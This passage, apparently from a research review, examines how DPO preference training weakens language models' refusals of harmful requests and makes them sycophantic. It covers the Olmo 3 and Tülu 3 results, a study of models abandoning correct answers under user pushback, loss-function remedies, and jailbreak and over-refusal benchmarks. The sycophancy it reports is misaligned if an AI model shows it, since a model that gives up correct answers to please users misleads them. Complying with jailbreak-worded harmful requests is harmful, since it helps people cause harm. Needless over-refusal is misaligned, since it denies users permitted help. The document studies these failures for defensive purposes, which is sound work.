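The developers also trained five models with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on instruction-following had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, and the one trained on general chat had a rate of 55.7%. The other three, trained on mathematics, code and a mixture, had rates between 20.2% and 35.1%. None of these categories is about safety, but the choice of category changed the unsafe rate by up to 45 percentage points. Although these models were trained with RL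 rather than DPO and had little safety training to lose, the spread is still evidence against the idea that training without safety prompts always makes a model less safe.

### Tülu 3 and Zephyr

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues published scores for Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RL. The 5.9-point drop during DPO is about a third of the gain from the safety examples in SFT.

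Tülu 3 is an imperfect example of DPO without safety prompts, because its preference set probably included harmful requests. Some of its DPO prompts came from the SFT mix, which contained safety data. However, the ratings used to label the pairs did not cover harmlessness. Some of the six tests count over-refusal, so the averages alone do not show how many more harmful requests the model answered.

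Zephyr 7B, a chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023, is a closer example of DPO training that disregards safety. Its developers ran DPO on UltraFeedback to make the model more helpful, and they published both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints. They also removed some of the safety behaviour built into their training data because this raised the model's score on a chat benchmark. Their model card warned that Zephyr was likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. But the Zephyr paper reports no refusal rates, and if the SFT checkpoint already refused few requests, DPO could not have reduced its refusals by much.

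### A behaviour that the DPO data never tested

The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 data probably included relevant safety pairs, so the models' safety scores cannot show whether DPO changes behaviour on kinds of prompt missing from the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence of this, though for a different behaviour.

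They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. After the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user pushes back, for example by asking whether the model is sure or claiming that a textbook disagrees. The measure is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer.

Blank and colleagues evaluated 49 checkpoints on 1,000 questions that all of these models had answered correctly, combining each with 11 objections. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B switched its answer in 12.5% of conversations after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RL. The margins of error are below one percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the jump during DPO.

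The result applies to objections that do not name another answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so there was little room for an increase. Several of the 11 objections also include an instruction for the model to correct itself, so some of the switching may come from following that instruction rather than deferring to the user's opinion.

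### Was the behaviour in the data after all?

The researchers looked for examples that could have taught the model to give in. Only about 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, or 4%, were multi-turn conversations. A keyword search narrowed these to 257 candidates, and an automatic rater found 11 in which the user made a factual correction. In each of the 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was of higher quality.

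The pairs did not favour agreement in general either. A language model scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's stated view, from 0 to 1, and chosen answers scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on average. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. On the face of it, training on these pairs should have led the model to correct people.

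Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two answers, measured in the model's activations, matched the change in the model's behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs and retraining had little effect on sycophancy. The amount of data mattered more. With random samples of pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the switching rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. A few bad examples are therefore unlikely to be the cause. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole set, so a reader checking individual pairs would not see it.

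### Where the signal comes from

In half of the Instruct data, one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. DPO's own mathematics suggests why this could matter. Call the two models C and R. Take two answers to the same prompt, one from each model. If nobody knows which model wrote which, the odds that y₁ is the chosen answer are

[p_C(y₁) × p_R(y₂)] / [p_C(y₂) × p_R(y₁)]

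where p_C and p_R are the probabilities under the two models. In the Bradley-Terry model, the same odds equal exp(r₁ − r₂), so the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

Putting this into the formula for DPO's best model gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]^(1/β)

DPO therefore teaches the ways C differs from R. If C gives a kind of answer more often than R, the trained model becomes more likely to give it, even if C rarely does. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections only 13.6% of the time, but that is more than 20 times the 0.6% rate of Qwen3 0.6B.

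The formula covers only the prompts in the data, so the difference between C and R may not carry over to conversations in which a user objects. Blank and colleagues tested this by training the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint on answers from 15 pairs of models, with prompts from the same source. The logarithm of the ratio between the switching rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The table shows five of the runs, which all started from a rate of 12.5%.

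| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Their own switching rates | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3% and 24.2% | 21.9% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the first run, but its full table of results gives 38.1%.)

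Swapping the chosen and rejected labels between the two Qwen models, with the same prompts and answers, lowered the rate at which the trained model gave in from 38.1% to 0.6%. The swap also lowered its accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the run with the original labels, since it was learning to prefer the weaker model's answers. But it could still answer the 1,000 test questions, so poor knowledge doesn't explain why it stopped giving in.

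The OLMo 2 rows help rule out another explanation, that learning from a larger model makes a model more sycophantic. In that family the smaller model gives in more often, and using its answers as the preferred ones produced the higher rate. The Llama row fits the theory less well. Its two models have almost the same switching rate, but the trained model's rate rose by more than nine points, so something other than the difference in sycophancy must contribute.

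### Was DPO responsible, or just more training?

SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the switching rate to 21.3%. This rise was less than half as large as DPO's, although SFT used a learning rate five times as high. Six other losses that use both chosen and rejected answers had at least as large an effect as DPO. The last column shows how often the model's second reply contained no readable answer.

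| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Switched to a wrong answer | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

The figures for IPO and especially APO-Down are unreliable because so many replies were unreadable. The ORPO figure is the most informative because ORPO's loss includes a cross-entropy term on the chosen answers, which DPO lacks, and ORPO's rate was still among the highest. The ORPO run used eight times DPO's learning rate, which may account for part of the increase. Even so, the cross-entropy term did not prevent a change in behaviour that the data never addressed.

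DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. The official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model switched in 11.4% of conversations after SFT, 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RL. Blank and colleagues then ran DPO on that model's SFT checkpoint with the same prompts but new answers from Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected), and the rate was 27.0%. Training the same checkpoint on Olmo 3's DPO data gave 28.6%.

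The comparison between 7.0% and 27.0% is close to a controlled experiment because both runs used the same starting model and prompts. Together with the label swap, it is the clearest evidence so far that DPO can strongly change a behaviour that its prompts never test. Blank and colleagues suggest that mixing answers from many models, as the official Tülu 3 data did, makes a large rise less likely because no single sycophantic model supplies all the chosen answers. In Olmo 3, training only on the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, which drew on 23 models, produced a rate of 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for training on the pairs from the two Qwen models.

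### Would refusals behave in the same way?

The study did not test refusals, and the same rule may not apply to them. If it does, the DPO stage could make the trained model safer or less safe, depending on whether the model that wrote the chosen answers refuses harmful requests more or less often than the model that wrote the rejected ones.

Olmo 3 Think offers a rough check of the sycophancy rule, because in all its DPO pairs the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, both with reasoning switched on. Latif and colleagues found that, in that mode, Qwen3 0.6B gave unsafe answers to 52.8% of the requests in SORRY-Bench and AILuminate combined, and Qwen3 8B to 20.0%. They did not test the 32B model, but if it is about as safe as the 8B one, the chosen answers came from a much safer model than the rejected ones. Under the sycophancy rule, Think's unsafe rate should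 then have fallen during DPO, but it rose on both benchmarks.

Either the rule doesn't extend to refusals, or another effect outweighed it. Likelihood displacement could be that effect, since some of the safety pairs may have contrasted one refusal with another. The Think SFT checkpoint was also safer to begin with than either of the tested Qwen models, so DPO had little room to improve its safety and more room to reduce it.

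The official Tülu 3 results are another reason not to use sycophancy to predict safety behaviour, or the reverse. During the same DPO stage, the model became less sycophantic while its average score on the safety tests fell by 5.9 points.

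## Which changes to the loss or the data keep refusals in place?

Some remedies change the loss so that chosen answers do not become less likely. Others add harmful requests to training, so that the loss depends on how the model answers them. A team whose preference pairs contain no harmful requests needs the second kind, but most proposed modifications to the loss are the first kind.

### Losses that hold up the chosen answer

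The simplest repair adds a cross-entropy term to DPO:

loss = DPO loss + α × [−log π(y⁺|x)] / (number of tokens in y⁺)

Pang and colleagues used this form in 2024 for iterative reasoning preference optimization, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions. Meta set α to 0.2 in its Llama 3 recipe the same year. Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), also from 2024, uses a similar loss but derives it differently, with the extra term intended to protect against errors in the reward that DPO implicitly learns.

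DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a penalty inside the margin m instead:

loss = −log σ(m − βλ × max(0, log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x)))

The penalty is zero while the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Once the answer becomes less likely than that, the penalty reduces the margin by βλ for each unit of log-probability lost.

ORPO has no reference model. Its loss is the average cross-entropy per token on the chosen answer plus a weighted preference term:

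loss = SFT loss per token + λ × [−log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻))]

Here odds(y) is p/(1 − p), and p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa introduced in the paper of that name, keeps the reference model but moves it out of the preference term:

loss = −log σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) + τ) + β × [c(y⁺) + c(y⁻)], where c(y) = log cosh(½ × log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])

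The function c is zero when an answer is as likely as under the reference model, and grows as the answer becomes more or less likely than that. It applies to each answer separately, so the loss now penalizes lowering both probabilities together below their reference values.

Models A and B from the earlier example, which have the same DPO loss, show how these losses differ. Compared with the reference model, model A makes the chosen answer less likely and the rejected one much less likely. Model B makes only the chosen answer more likely.

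| Loss | Start | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO + cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Suan, β = 0.1, τ = 1 | 0.31 | 2.36 | 1.43 |

With a cross-entropy weight of 0.2, model A still has a much lower loss than the starting model. The cross-entropy term is lower for model B than for model A, but training can still make the chosen answer less likely. Under DPO-Positive and ORPO, model A has a higher loss than the starting model. Under Suan, both models do, because each has moved far from the reference, and the loss is lowest at a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

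In Cherednichenko and Klypa's Gemma-2 run, Suan largely avoided DPO's drop in the likelihood of chosen responses. Averaged over their models, its unsafe rate was nearly as low as DPO's, with less over-refusal and better answers. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, since they tuned its settings on safety, compliance and helpfulness but ran the other methods with published defaults. They also tested a range of β values for DPO and Suan on Llama-3.1, and Suan did better on over-refusal and helpfulness at every value.

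Suan's preference term uses raw log-probabilities, which are lower for longer answers. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token rejected answer already has a log-probability about 11 lower than a 50-token chosen one. The term then has almost no gradient, so Suan would learn very little from the pair.

None of these changes makes up for missing safety prompts, since every term, including Suan's regulariser, covers only the answers in the preference pairs.

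### Three repairs for the SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues tested three repairs for the fall in refusals in their SORRY-Bench experiment.

The first was a cross-entropy term, which prevented the drop in refusals. Its weight was chosen from 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The best weight was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT, a tenfold difference between two models trained in the same way, so a published value such as 0.2 is only a starting point.

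The second repair kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two answers the model represents least similarly. The scores were adjusted for length so that the filter would not simply select by length. This filtering raised refusal rates more than the cross-entropy term did. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training.

The filtered set kept 5% of a training split of about 370 prompts, or about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch of 32. Such a short run would limit the damage whichever pairs it used, but that alone does not explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals dropped again with larger shares.

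The third repair replaced the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from a range of other models. In every pair, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was not. The chosen answers became more likely during training, and refusals did not fall. Higher learning rates were unstable on these pairs, so this run used one-fifth of the original rate, which may explain part of the difference.

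The second and third repairs both favour pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high CHES scores, so the filter mostly removed them. A team could apply much the same rule using a refusal classifier, without access to the model's hidden embeddings.

### What a safety pair has to contrast

Besides displacement, a preference pair made of two refusals has another weakness. It can teach the model which refusal is better worded, but it does not directly train the model to refuse, because the decision to refuse is common to both answers and cancels in the DPO margin. The decision to answer cancels in the same way when both answers comply. If the rejected answer provides the harmful help, the decision no longer cancels, and training favours refusing.

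DPO pairs that contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer are hard to obtain from a model that already refuses reliably. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) first trained models on a large set of refusals and benign answers, then built DPO pairs from the models' own samples. It drew three answers to each harmful prompt and kept a pair only if the samples included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, a set with about 208,000 harmful SFT examples produced only 5,088 harmful pairs.

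This rule focuses training on prompts where the model still fails, which suits a project meant to improve safety. It suits a helpfulness run less well, because the run might erode refusals that the model currently gives every time, and prompts that the model always refuses produce no pairs. Harmful answers from another model would supply the missing pairs, as in the human-labelled pairs that Razin and colleagues used.

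Safety pairs also need to include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, or the model can learn to refuse anything similar. Neuwinger and colleagues used a language model to replace the words that made a prompt harmful with labelled slots, translate the resulting template, and fill the slots with either harmful or harmless terms. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so the model being trained has to base its response on what the request is for.

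Even then, length alone could have become a cue for refusing, because almost all the short "write" or "explain" requests in the safety data were paired with refusals. The researchers therefore added about 25,000 short benign requests with helpful answers to the SFT data, and 14,909 pairs of the same kind to the DPO data.

Benign labels also need checking, because safety experts who reviewed a sample of the prompts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Some refusals counted as over-refusal may therefore be justified, and training on harmful-looking prompts wrongly labelled benign could teach a model to help with harmful requests.

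### How many safety pairs?

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models trained with SFT and then DPO. Nearly all the DPO prompts came from the SFT data. The only source added for the DPO stage was a safety set, AnswerCarefully Self-Instruct, which supplied 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs (0.8%) for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,327 of 144,131 (0.9%) for the larger one.

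The SFT model wrote four answers to each prompt, and another model scored them. Answers to the safety prompts received a safety score from 1 to 5 instead of the helpfulness score used elsewhere. A safety pair was kept only if the better answer scored above 3 and at least one point higher than the other. This rule excludes pairs of two bad answers, but an answer scoring 5 can still be paired with one scoring 4, and both might be refusals. As with the Apertus data, a prompt produced no pairs if the model's answers were all equally good.

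We can't tell from the number of pairs whether a share below 1% is enough, and results from other models suggest that the share predicts safety poorly. Olmo 3 and most of the Arabic models became less safe during DPO despite much larger shares. For Apertus, harmful pairs made up 8.7% of the DPO set, and the unsafe rate fell. The rest of that set rewarded helping over refusing, the contrast most likely to weaken refusals.

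These cases differ in almost everything else, including the starting models and how the developers picked the answers, so they are not evidence that any particular percentage is safe.

### Replaying refusals, or penalising change on harmful prompts

A team can also add a second term to the loss that uses harmful requests without needing a rejected answer. One version replays SFT refusals:

loss = DPO loss + α × average of [−log π(r|x_h)] over stored refusals r of harmful requests x_h

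Unlike the usual cross-entropy term, this one applies to refusals, so it does address missing safety prompts. Another version penalises any change in the model's answers to a separate set of harmful requests:

loss = DPO loss + k × average of KL(π ‖ π_ref) over harmful requests x_h

Estimating this KL divergence requires sampling answers from the model during training, which slows DPO down. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), avoids this because the answers come from the reference model and can be sampled once, before training. It is the average of log π_ref(r|x_h) − log π(r|x_h) over those answers. The first term does not change during training, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy on the reference model's answers.

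The penalty in this direction therefore replays the model's own answers, including any harmful ones. Keeping only the refusals turns it back into the first version, which can also correct some of the old failures. The *Index SLM Technical Report* found that refusals written by the model itself had fewer side effects than human-written ones.

The toy model, which starts out refusing 95% of harmful requests, allows a rough comparison. Suppose training now includes one harmful example for every nine harmless pairs. Training can then change both b, the general tendency to refuse, and w, the extra tendency to refuse harmful prompts.

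| Added for every nine harmless pairs | Refuses harmful requests after 89 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| One DPO pair, refusal over harmful answer | about 50% |
| Cross-entropy on one refusal | about 82% |
| KL penalty on one harmful request, k = 1 | about 83% |

The safety pair helps least because, with β = 0.1, its gradient barely grows as refusals weaken. The cross-entropy gradient is small while the model refuses 95% of the time, but it grows as refusals weaken, until it balances the opposing gradient. The KL penalty behaves in much the same way. In every row, the model refuses less than 0.5% of harmless requests, since it can raise w while b falls.

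These conditions are invented, and a real model may not separate harmful from harmless prompts as cleanly as this. The evidence from trained models is indirect. After a short SFT run had removed a model's refusals, Guo, Chen and colleagues restored them with ten safety examples, but they did not replay refusals during a DPO run on helpfulness pairs. Replay can also raise over-refusal if the stored set contains only refusals, so the set should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

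### A safety stage at the end

A team that has already trained its model can add a separate safety stage. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO on about 2,000 safety examples with Llama and Qwen chat models, and reported that attack success fell by 10% to 30%. It put the computing cost at about $3 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Neuwinger and colleagues used a much larger training stage. In their main runs, they trained finished chat models with SFT and then DPO. About a quarter of the SFT training signal came from safety data, including the benign lookalikes, and the rest came from general instruction data. The DPO loss included a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.2. The table gives results on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and their harmless counterparts, averaged over up to 60 languages.

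| Model | Unsafe rate: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

In the three models that began with unsafe rates above 10%, SFT produced most of the reduction in unsafe responses to harmful requests. DPO then lowered over-refusal in all four models without a clear loss of safety. Llama's unsafe rate rose from 1.7% to 2.0%, which is within the margin of error. So DPO pairs that mostly discourage refusal need not undo safety training. The harmful pairs, the cross-entropy term and the earlier SFT could each have helped preserve safety, but the runs do not separate their effects.

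The effect carried over to languages without safety training data. Llama's unsafe rate on translated requests fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the languages the safety data covered and from 16.0% to 2.1% in those it left out.

The same tests also show what the stage had to repair in Olmo 3. On a second set of harmful requests, drawn from WildGuardMix, the multilingual unsafe rate rose from 5.6% in the developers' SFT checkpoint to 15.1% in their finished Instruct model. Over-refusal fell from 12.0% to 3.1% between the two. The toy model showed roughly the same pattern, but this comparison covers both DPO and RL, so it does not show how much each contributed.

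The safety stage lowered scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems, from 84.0 to 68.5 for Llama and from 63.3 to 51.4 for Apertus 8B. Most of the drop happened during SFT, and the researchers suspect that the quality of their general instruction data was the cause. Llama's over-refusal barely changed on the harmless twins, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench, a separate English benchmark, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals may be correct, because the judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

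Starting earlier in the pipeline made little difference to safety in the Apertus runs. The final unsafe rate was 1.5% when training began from the base model, 1.3% from the developers' SFT checkpoint and 1.4% from the finished chat model. In all three cases, however, the safety data came last. A later DPO run on helpfulness pairs could weaken refusals again.

### SafeDPO and the need for labels

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds safety labels to the preference data. As Cherednichenko and Klypa describe it, the method first edits the pairs. If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The loss is then

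loss = −log σ(m − Δ × (h⁻ − h⁺))

where h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. When a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one, the margin has to exceed Δ before the loss falls to the level at which an ordinary pair starts. With Δ = 2, the factor that scales the gradient is 0.88 at the start of training instead of DPO's 0.5.

If all the answers are safe, every h is zero and SafeDPO is exactly DPO. The method therefore has no effect on a set of harmless helpfulness pairs. (Suan does not need safety labels.)

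SafeDPO is better suited to data in which people sometimes preferred the unsafe answer. Such preferences may be why the Chatbot Arena pairs lowered safety so much in Ivison and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has reported running SafeDPO on those pairs. SafeDPO would not remove pairs in which both answers are refusals, because both count as safe.

In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests on safety pairs, SafeDPO reduced unsafe answers about as much as DPO. Both methods also increased over-refusal and made answers worse. In the Gemma-2 run, both made the chosen answers less likely, so SafeDPO's added labels did not prevent this displacement.

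### Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoid the problem?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (November 2025) reports that this training improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five adversarial benchmarks, whereas SFT on the same kind of task tends to reduce safety.

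One possible reason comes from the toy model, where this kind of training pushes on b in proportion to P × (1 − P) multiplied by the difference in average reward between refusing and answering. P is the probability of refusing a training prompt. If the reward difference is 1, the push is 0.045 when the model refuses 4.7% of harmless prompts and 0.0009 when it refuses 0.1%. DPO's push hardly shrinks over the same range. The model rarely refuses mathematics problems, so there are few refusals for training on them to discourage.

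If this explanation is right, the finding should apply to DPO only for some kinds of data. It should hold for pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, like those in PRM800k, because they contain no refusals for training to discourage, but it may not hold for pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal.

The result does not guarantee that reinforcement learning in general preserves refusals, since Olmo 3 Instruct's unsafe rate rose slightly on one benchmark during its RL stage. That stage did not test verifiable rewards alone, because some of its rewards came from a judge model rather than a program.

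### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on chosen answers | Falling chosen probability | Prevented the refusal drop on SORRY-Bench | Weight needs tuning; can speed up erosion if all prompts are harmless |
| DPO-Positive, ORPO | Falling chosen probability | ORPO's safety results were mixed | An extra weight to tune |
| Suan | Falling chosen probability | Less over-refusal than DPO in Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests on safety pairs | Two settings to tune; sensitive to length differences |
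| Removing similar pairs | Falling chosen probability | Raised refusals more than cross-entropy in Razin and colleagues' test | Discarded 95% of a small dataset |
| Mixing in safety pairs | Missing safety prompts | Mixed: the unsafe rate fell in Apertus but rose in Olmo 3 | Needs harmful answers and harmless lookalikes |
| Replay or a KL penalty on harmful prompts | Missing safety prompts | Toy model and indirect evidence from SFT | Extra computation; can preserve old failures or raise over-refusal |
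| Safety stage afterwards | Refusals already weakened | Llama's unsafe rate fell from 15.9% to 2.0% in Neuwinger and colleagues' runs | Lower mathematics scores; over-refusal in some tests |
| SafeDPO | Pairs that prefer unsafe answers | About as safe as DPO on safety pairs | Safety labels for every answer |
| Verifiable rewards instead of pairs | Training that discourages refusing | Kept safety on five benchmarks | Works only for tasks with checkable answers |

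## Which behaviours should be tested after DPO?

After a DPO run, a team should test the model on plain harmful requests, harmful requests worded to get around refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful. It should report the three scores separately, because one can fall while the average barely changes. Which other tests are needed depends on how the model will be used and on the preference pairs.

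### What the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 suites contain

Lambert and colleagues scored Tülu 3 on six safety tests, and Ettinger and colleagues used the same six while developing Olmo 3. The table gives the prompt counts for Olmo 3.

| Test | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | Mostly plain harmful requests, including some about copyright |
| WildGuardTest | 749 | Adversarially worded prompts |
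| DoAnythingNow | 300 | Harmful requests inside ready-made text meant to get round refusals |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Harmful requests using 13 types of attack |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful, 250 harmless | Adversarially worded requests of both kinds |
| XSTest | 200 harmful, 250 harmless | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes |

The safety score is the plain average of the six results. For WildJailbreak, Ettinger and colleagues first average the harmful and harmless halves.

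A model that refuses every prompt would score 100 on four of the six tests, 50 on WildJailbreak and 44 on XSTest, for an average of about 82. The finished 7B Think model, which answers questions, scored 70.7.

This problem occurs in practice. K2-V2 Instruct, an open 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, had the highest safety average (88.5) in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison with their 32B Think model. It refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

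The average can also hide changes during DPO. These are the scores of the two Olmo 3 Instruct models before and after DPO, and higher is always better.

| Test | 7B, SFT → DPO | 32B, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.7 → 94.3 | 90.5 → 93.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 98.8 → 99.8 | 98.9 → 98.3 |
| DoAnythingNow | 90.0 → 82.9 | 93.6 → 84.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 84.8 → 85.2 | 91.3 → 86.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 80.9 → 72.5 | 83.5 → 51.5 |
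| WildJailbreak, harmless | 88.1 → 96.4 | 86.9 → 99.6 |
| XSTest | 91.3 → 93.1 | 93.0 → 95.1 |
| Average | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

The 7B model's average hardly moved because its losses and gains cancelled out. On WildJailbreak, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 8.4 points, while its answer rate on harmless ones rose by 8.3. The 32B model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell by 32 points, but its average fell by only 3.2. Its HarmBench score went up, so a team that ran only HarmBench would have concluded that DPO had made the model safer.

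Tülu 3 shows a similar pattern. During DPO, the 8B model's DoAnythingNow score fell from 88.3 to 69.7, which accounts for more than half of the drop in its average safety score. Its WildGuardTest score stayed at about 99, and its XSTest score rose by two points.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran four safety tests that they had not used during development:

- **StrongREJECT** measures how much useful help a model gives with forbidden requests.
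- **ToxiGen** checks whether a model will add to a list of toxic sentences about a group of people.
- **BBQ** tests for social stereotypes.
- **WMDP** asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The WMDP score is the share of wrong answers, so a model can look less safe because it has learned more biology. The score does not measure refusal and is of little use for detecting safety erosion.

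Tests held back from development are valuable because developers can tune a recipe to the tests they watch. Lambert and colleagues kept such tests for Tülu 3's other skills but had none for safety. In Olmo 3, StrongREJECT fell by 4.3 points for the 7B Instruct model and 6.2 for the 32B, though neither model's WildGuardTest score moved by more than one point. The training data included prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that WildGuardTest belongs to, so familiarity may have helped there. (It did not save WildJailbreak, which also supplied training prompts.)

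Neither suite tests sycophancy, harmful requests spread over several turns, languages other than English, or how a model acts when it has tools. Tülu 3's developers ran TruthfulQA but classified it as a test of knowledge.

### Plain harmful requests, by category

A safety score totalled over all topics can hide the loss of safe behaviour in a whole category. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety more on some topics than on others.

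*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined ten older sets of harmful requests and found them badly unbalanced. Requests about self-harm, for example, were about a third as common as requests about fraud. SORRY-Bench itself has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. If a model went from refusing every request in one category to refusing none, its overall refusal rate would fall by only 2.3 percentage points, so refusal rates should be reported for each category even when a benchmark is balanced.

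SORRY-Bench counts an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including a "Sure" with nothing useful after it. This rule suits comparisons of a model before and after DPO, because DPO may change the tone of an answer without changing its substance.

Each of the benchmark's categories has only ten requests, so one changed answer moves a category's score by ten points. Small changes are easier to see in the benchmark's four broader domains. In some categories, whether the model should refuse depends on the developer's policy. When Xie and colleagues tested over 50 models, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A developer who wants the model to give legal advice should drop that category before running the benchmark.

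*AILuminate* (2025), the MLCommons benchmark, also sorts its requests by type of hazard. It is a good second source because a different organisation wrote the prompts. Its grades run from Poor to Excellent, but a team that runs the prompts itself, as Latif and colleagues did, gets an unofficial grade. For a DPO comparison, the unsafe rate in each hazard category is more informative than the grade.

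HarmBench is the most common choice, but a published score is a poor baseline for a team's own run because papers use different prompts and metrics. Ettinger and colleagues used 320 prompts, while *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used 602. Neuwinger and colleagues used 200, leaving out requests about copyright and those that depend on an attached document. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports the share of prompts that the model refuses, while Ettinger and colleagues report the share of answers that a classifier labels safe.

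*Safety for Whom?* reports both an unsafe rate and a refusal rate for the same answers, a practice worth copying. If refusals fall but unsafe answers do not rise, the model may be giving safe advice where it used to decline. A fall in refusals together with a rise in unsafe answers is much stronger evidence that the model has lost safety behaviour.

### Requests worded to get round refusals

In Tülu 3 and the Olmo 3 Instruct models, the largest losses during DPO were on adversarial prompts. The toy model with log-odds of refusing may explain why. If training lowers the log-odds by 1 for every harmful request, a request that the model refused 99% of the time is now refused 97% of the time, a change few tests would detect. A request that it refused 80% of the time is now refused 60% of the time. Adversarial wording tends to produce requests that the model already refused less often, so adversarial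 tests can detect a weakening that tests with plain requests miss.

Current models differ far more on adversarial requests than on plain ones. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests. Qwen3-max complied with 0.33% of them, but with 11.07% when they were written as attacks. Neuwinger and colleagues found a wider gap in Apertus v1.5 8B, whose unsafe rate was 1.8% on localised harmful requests and 24.6% on a set that put such requests inside adversarial text.

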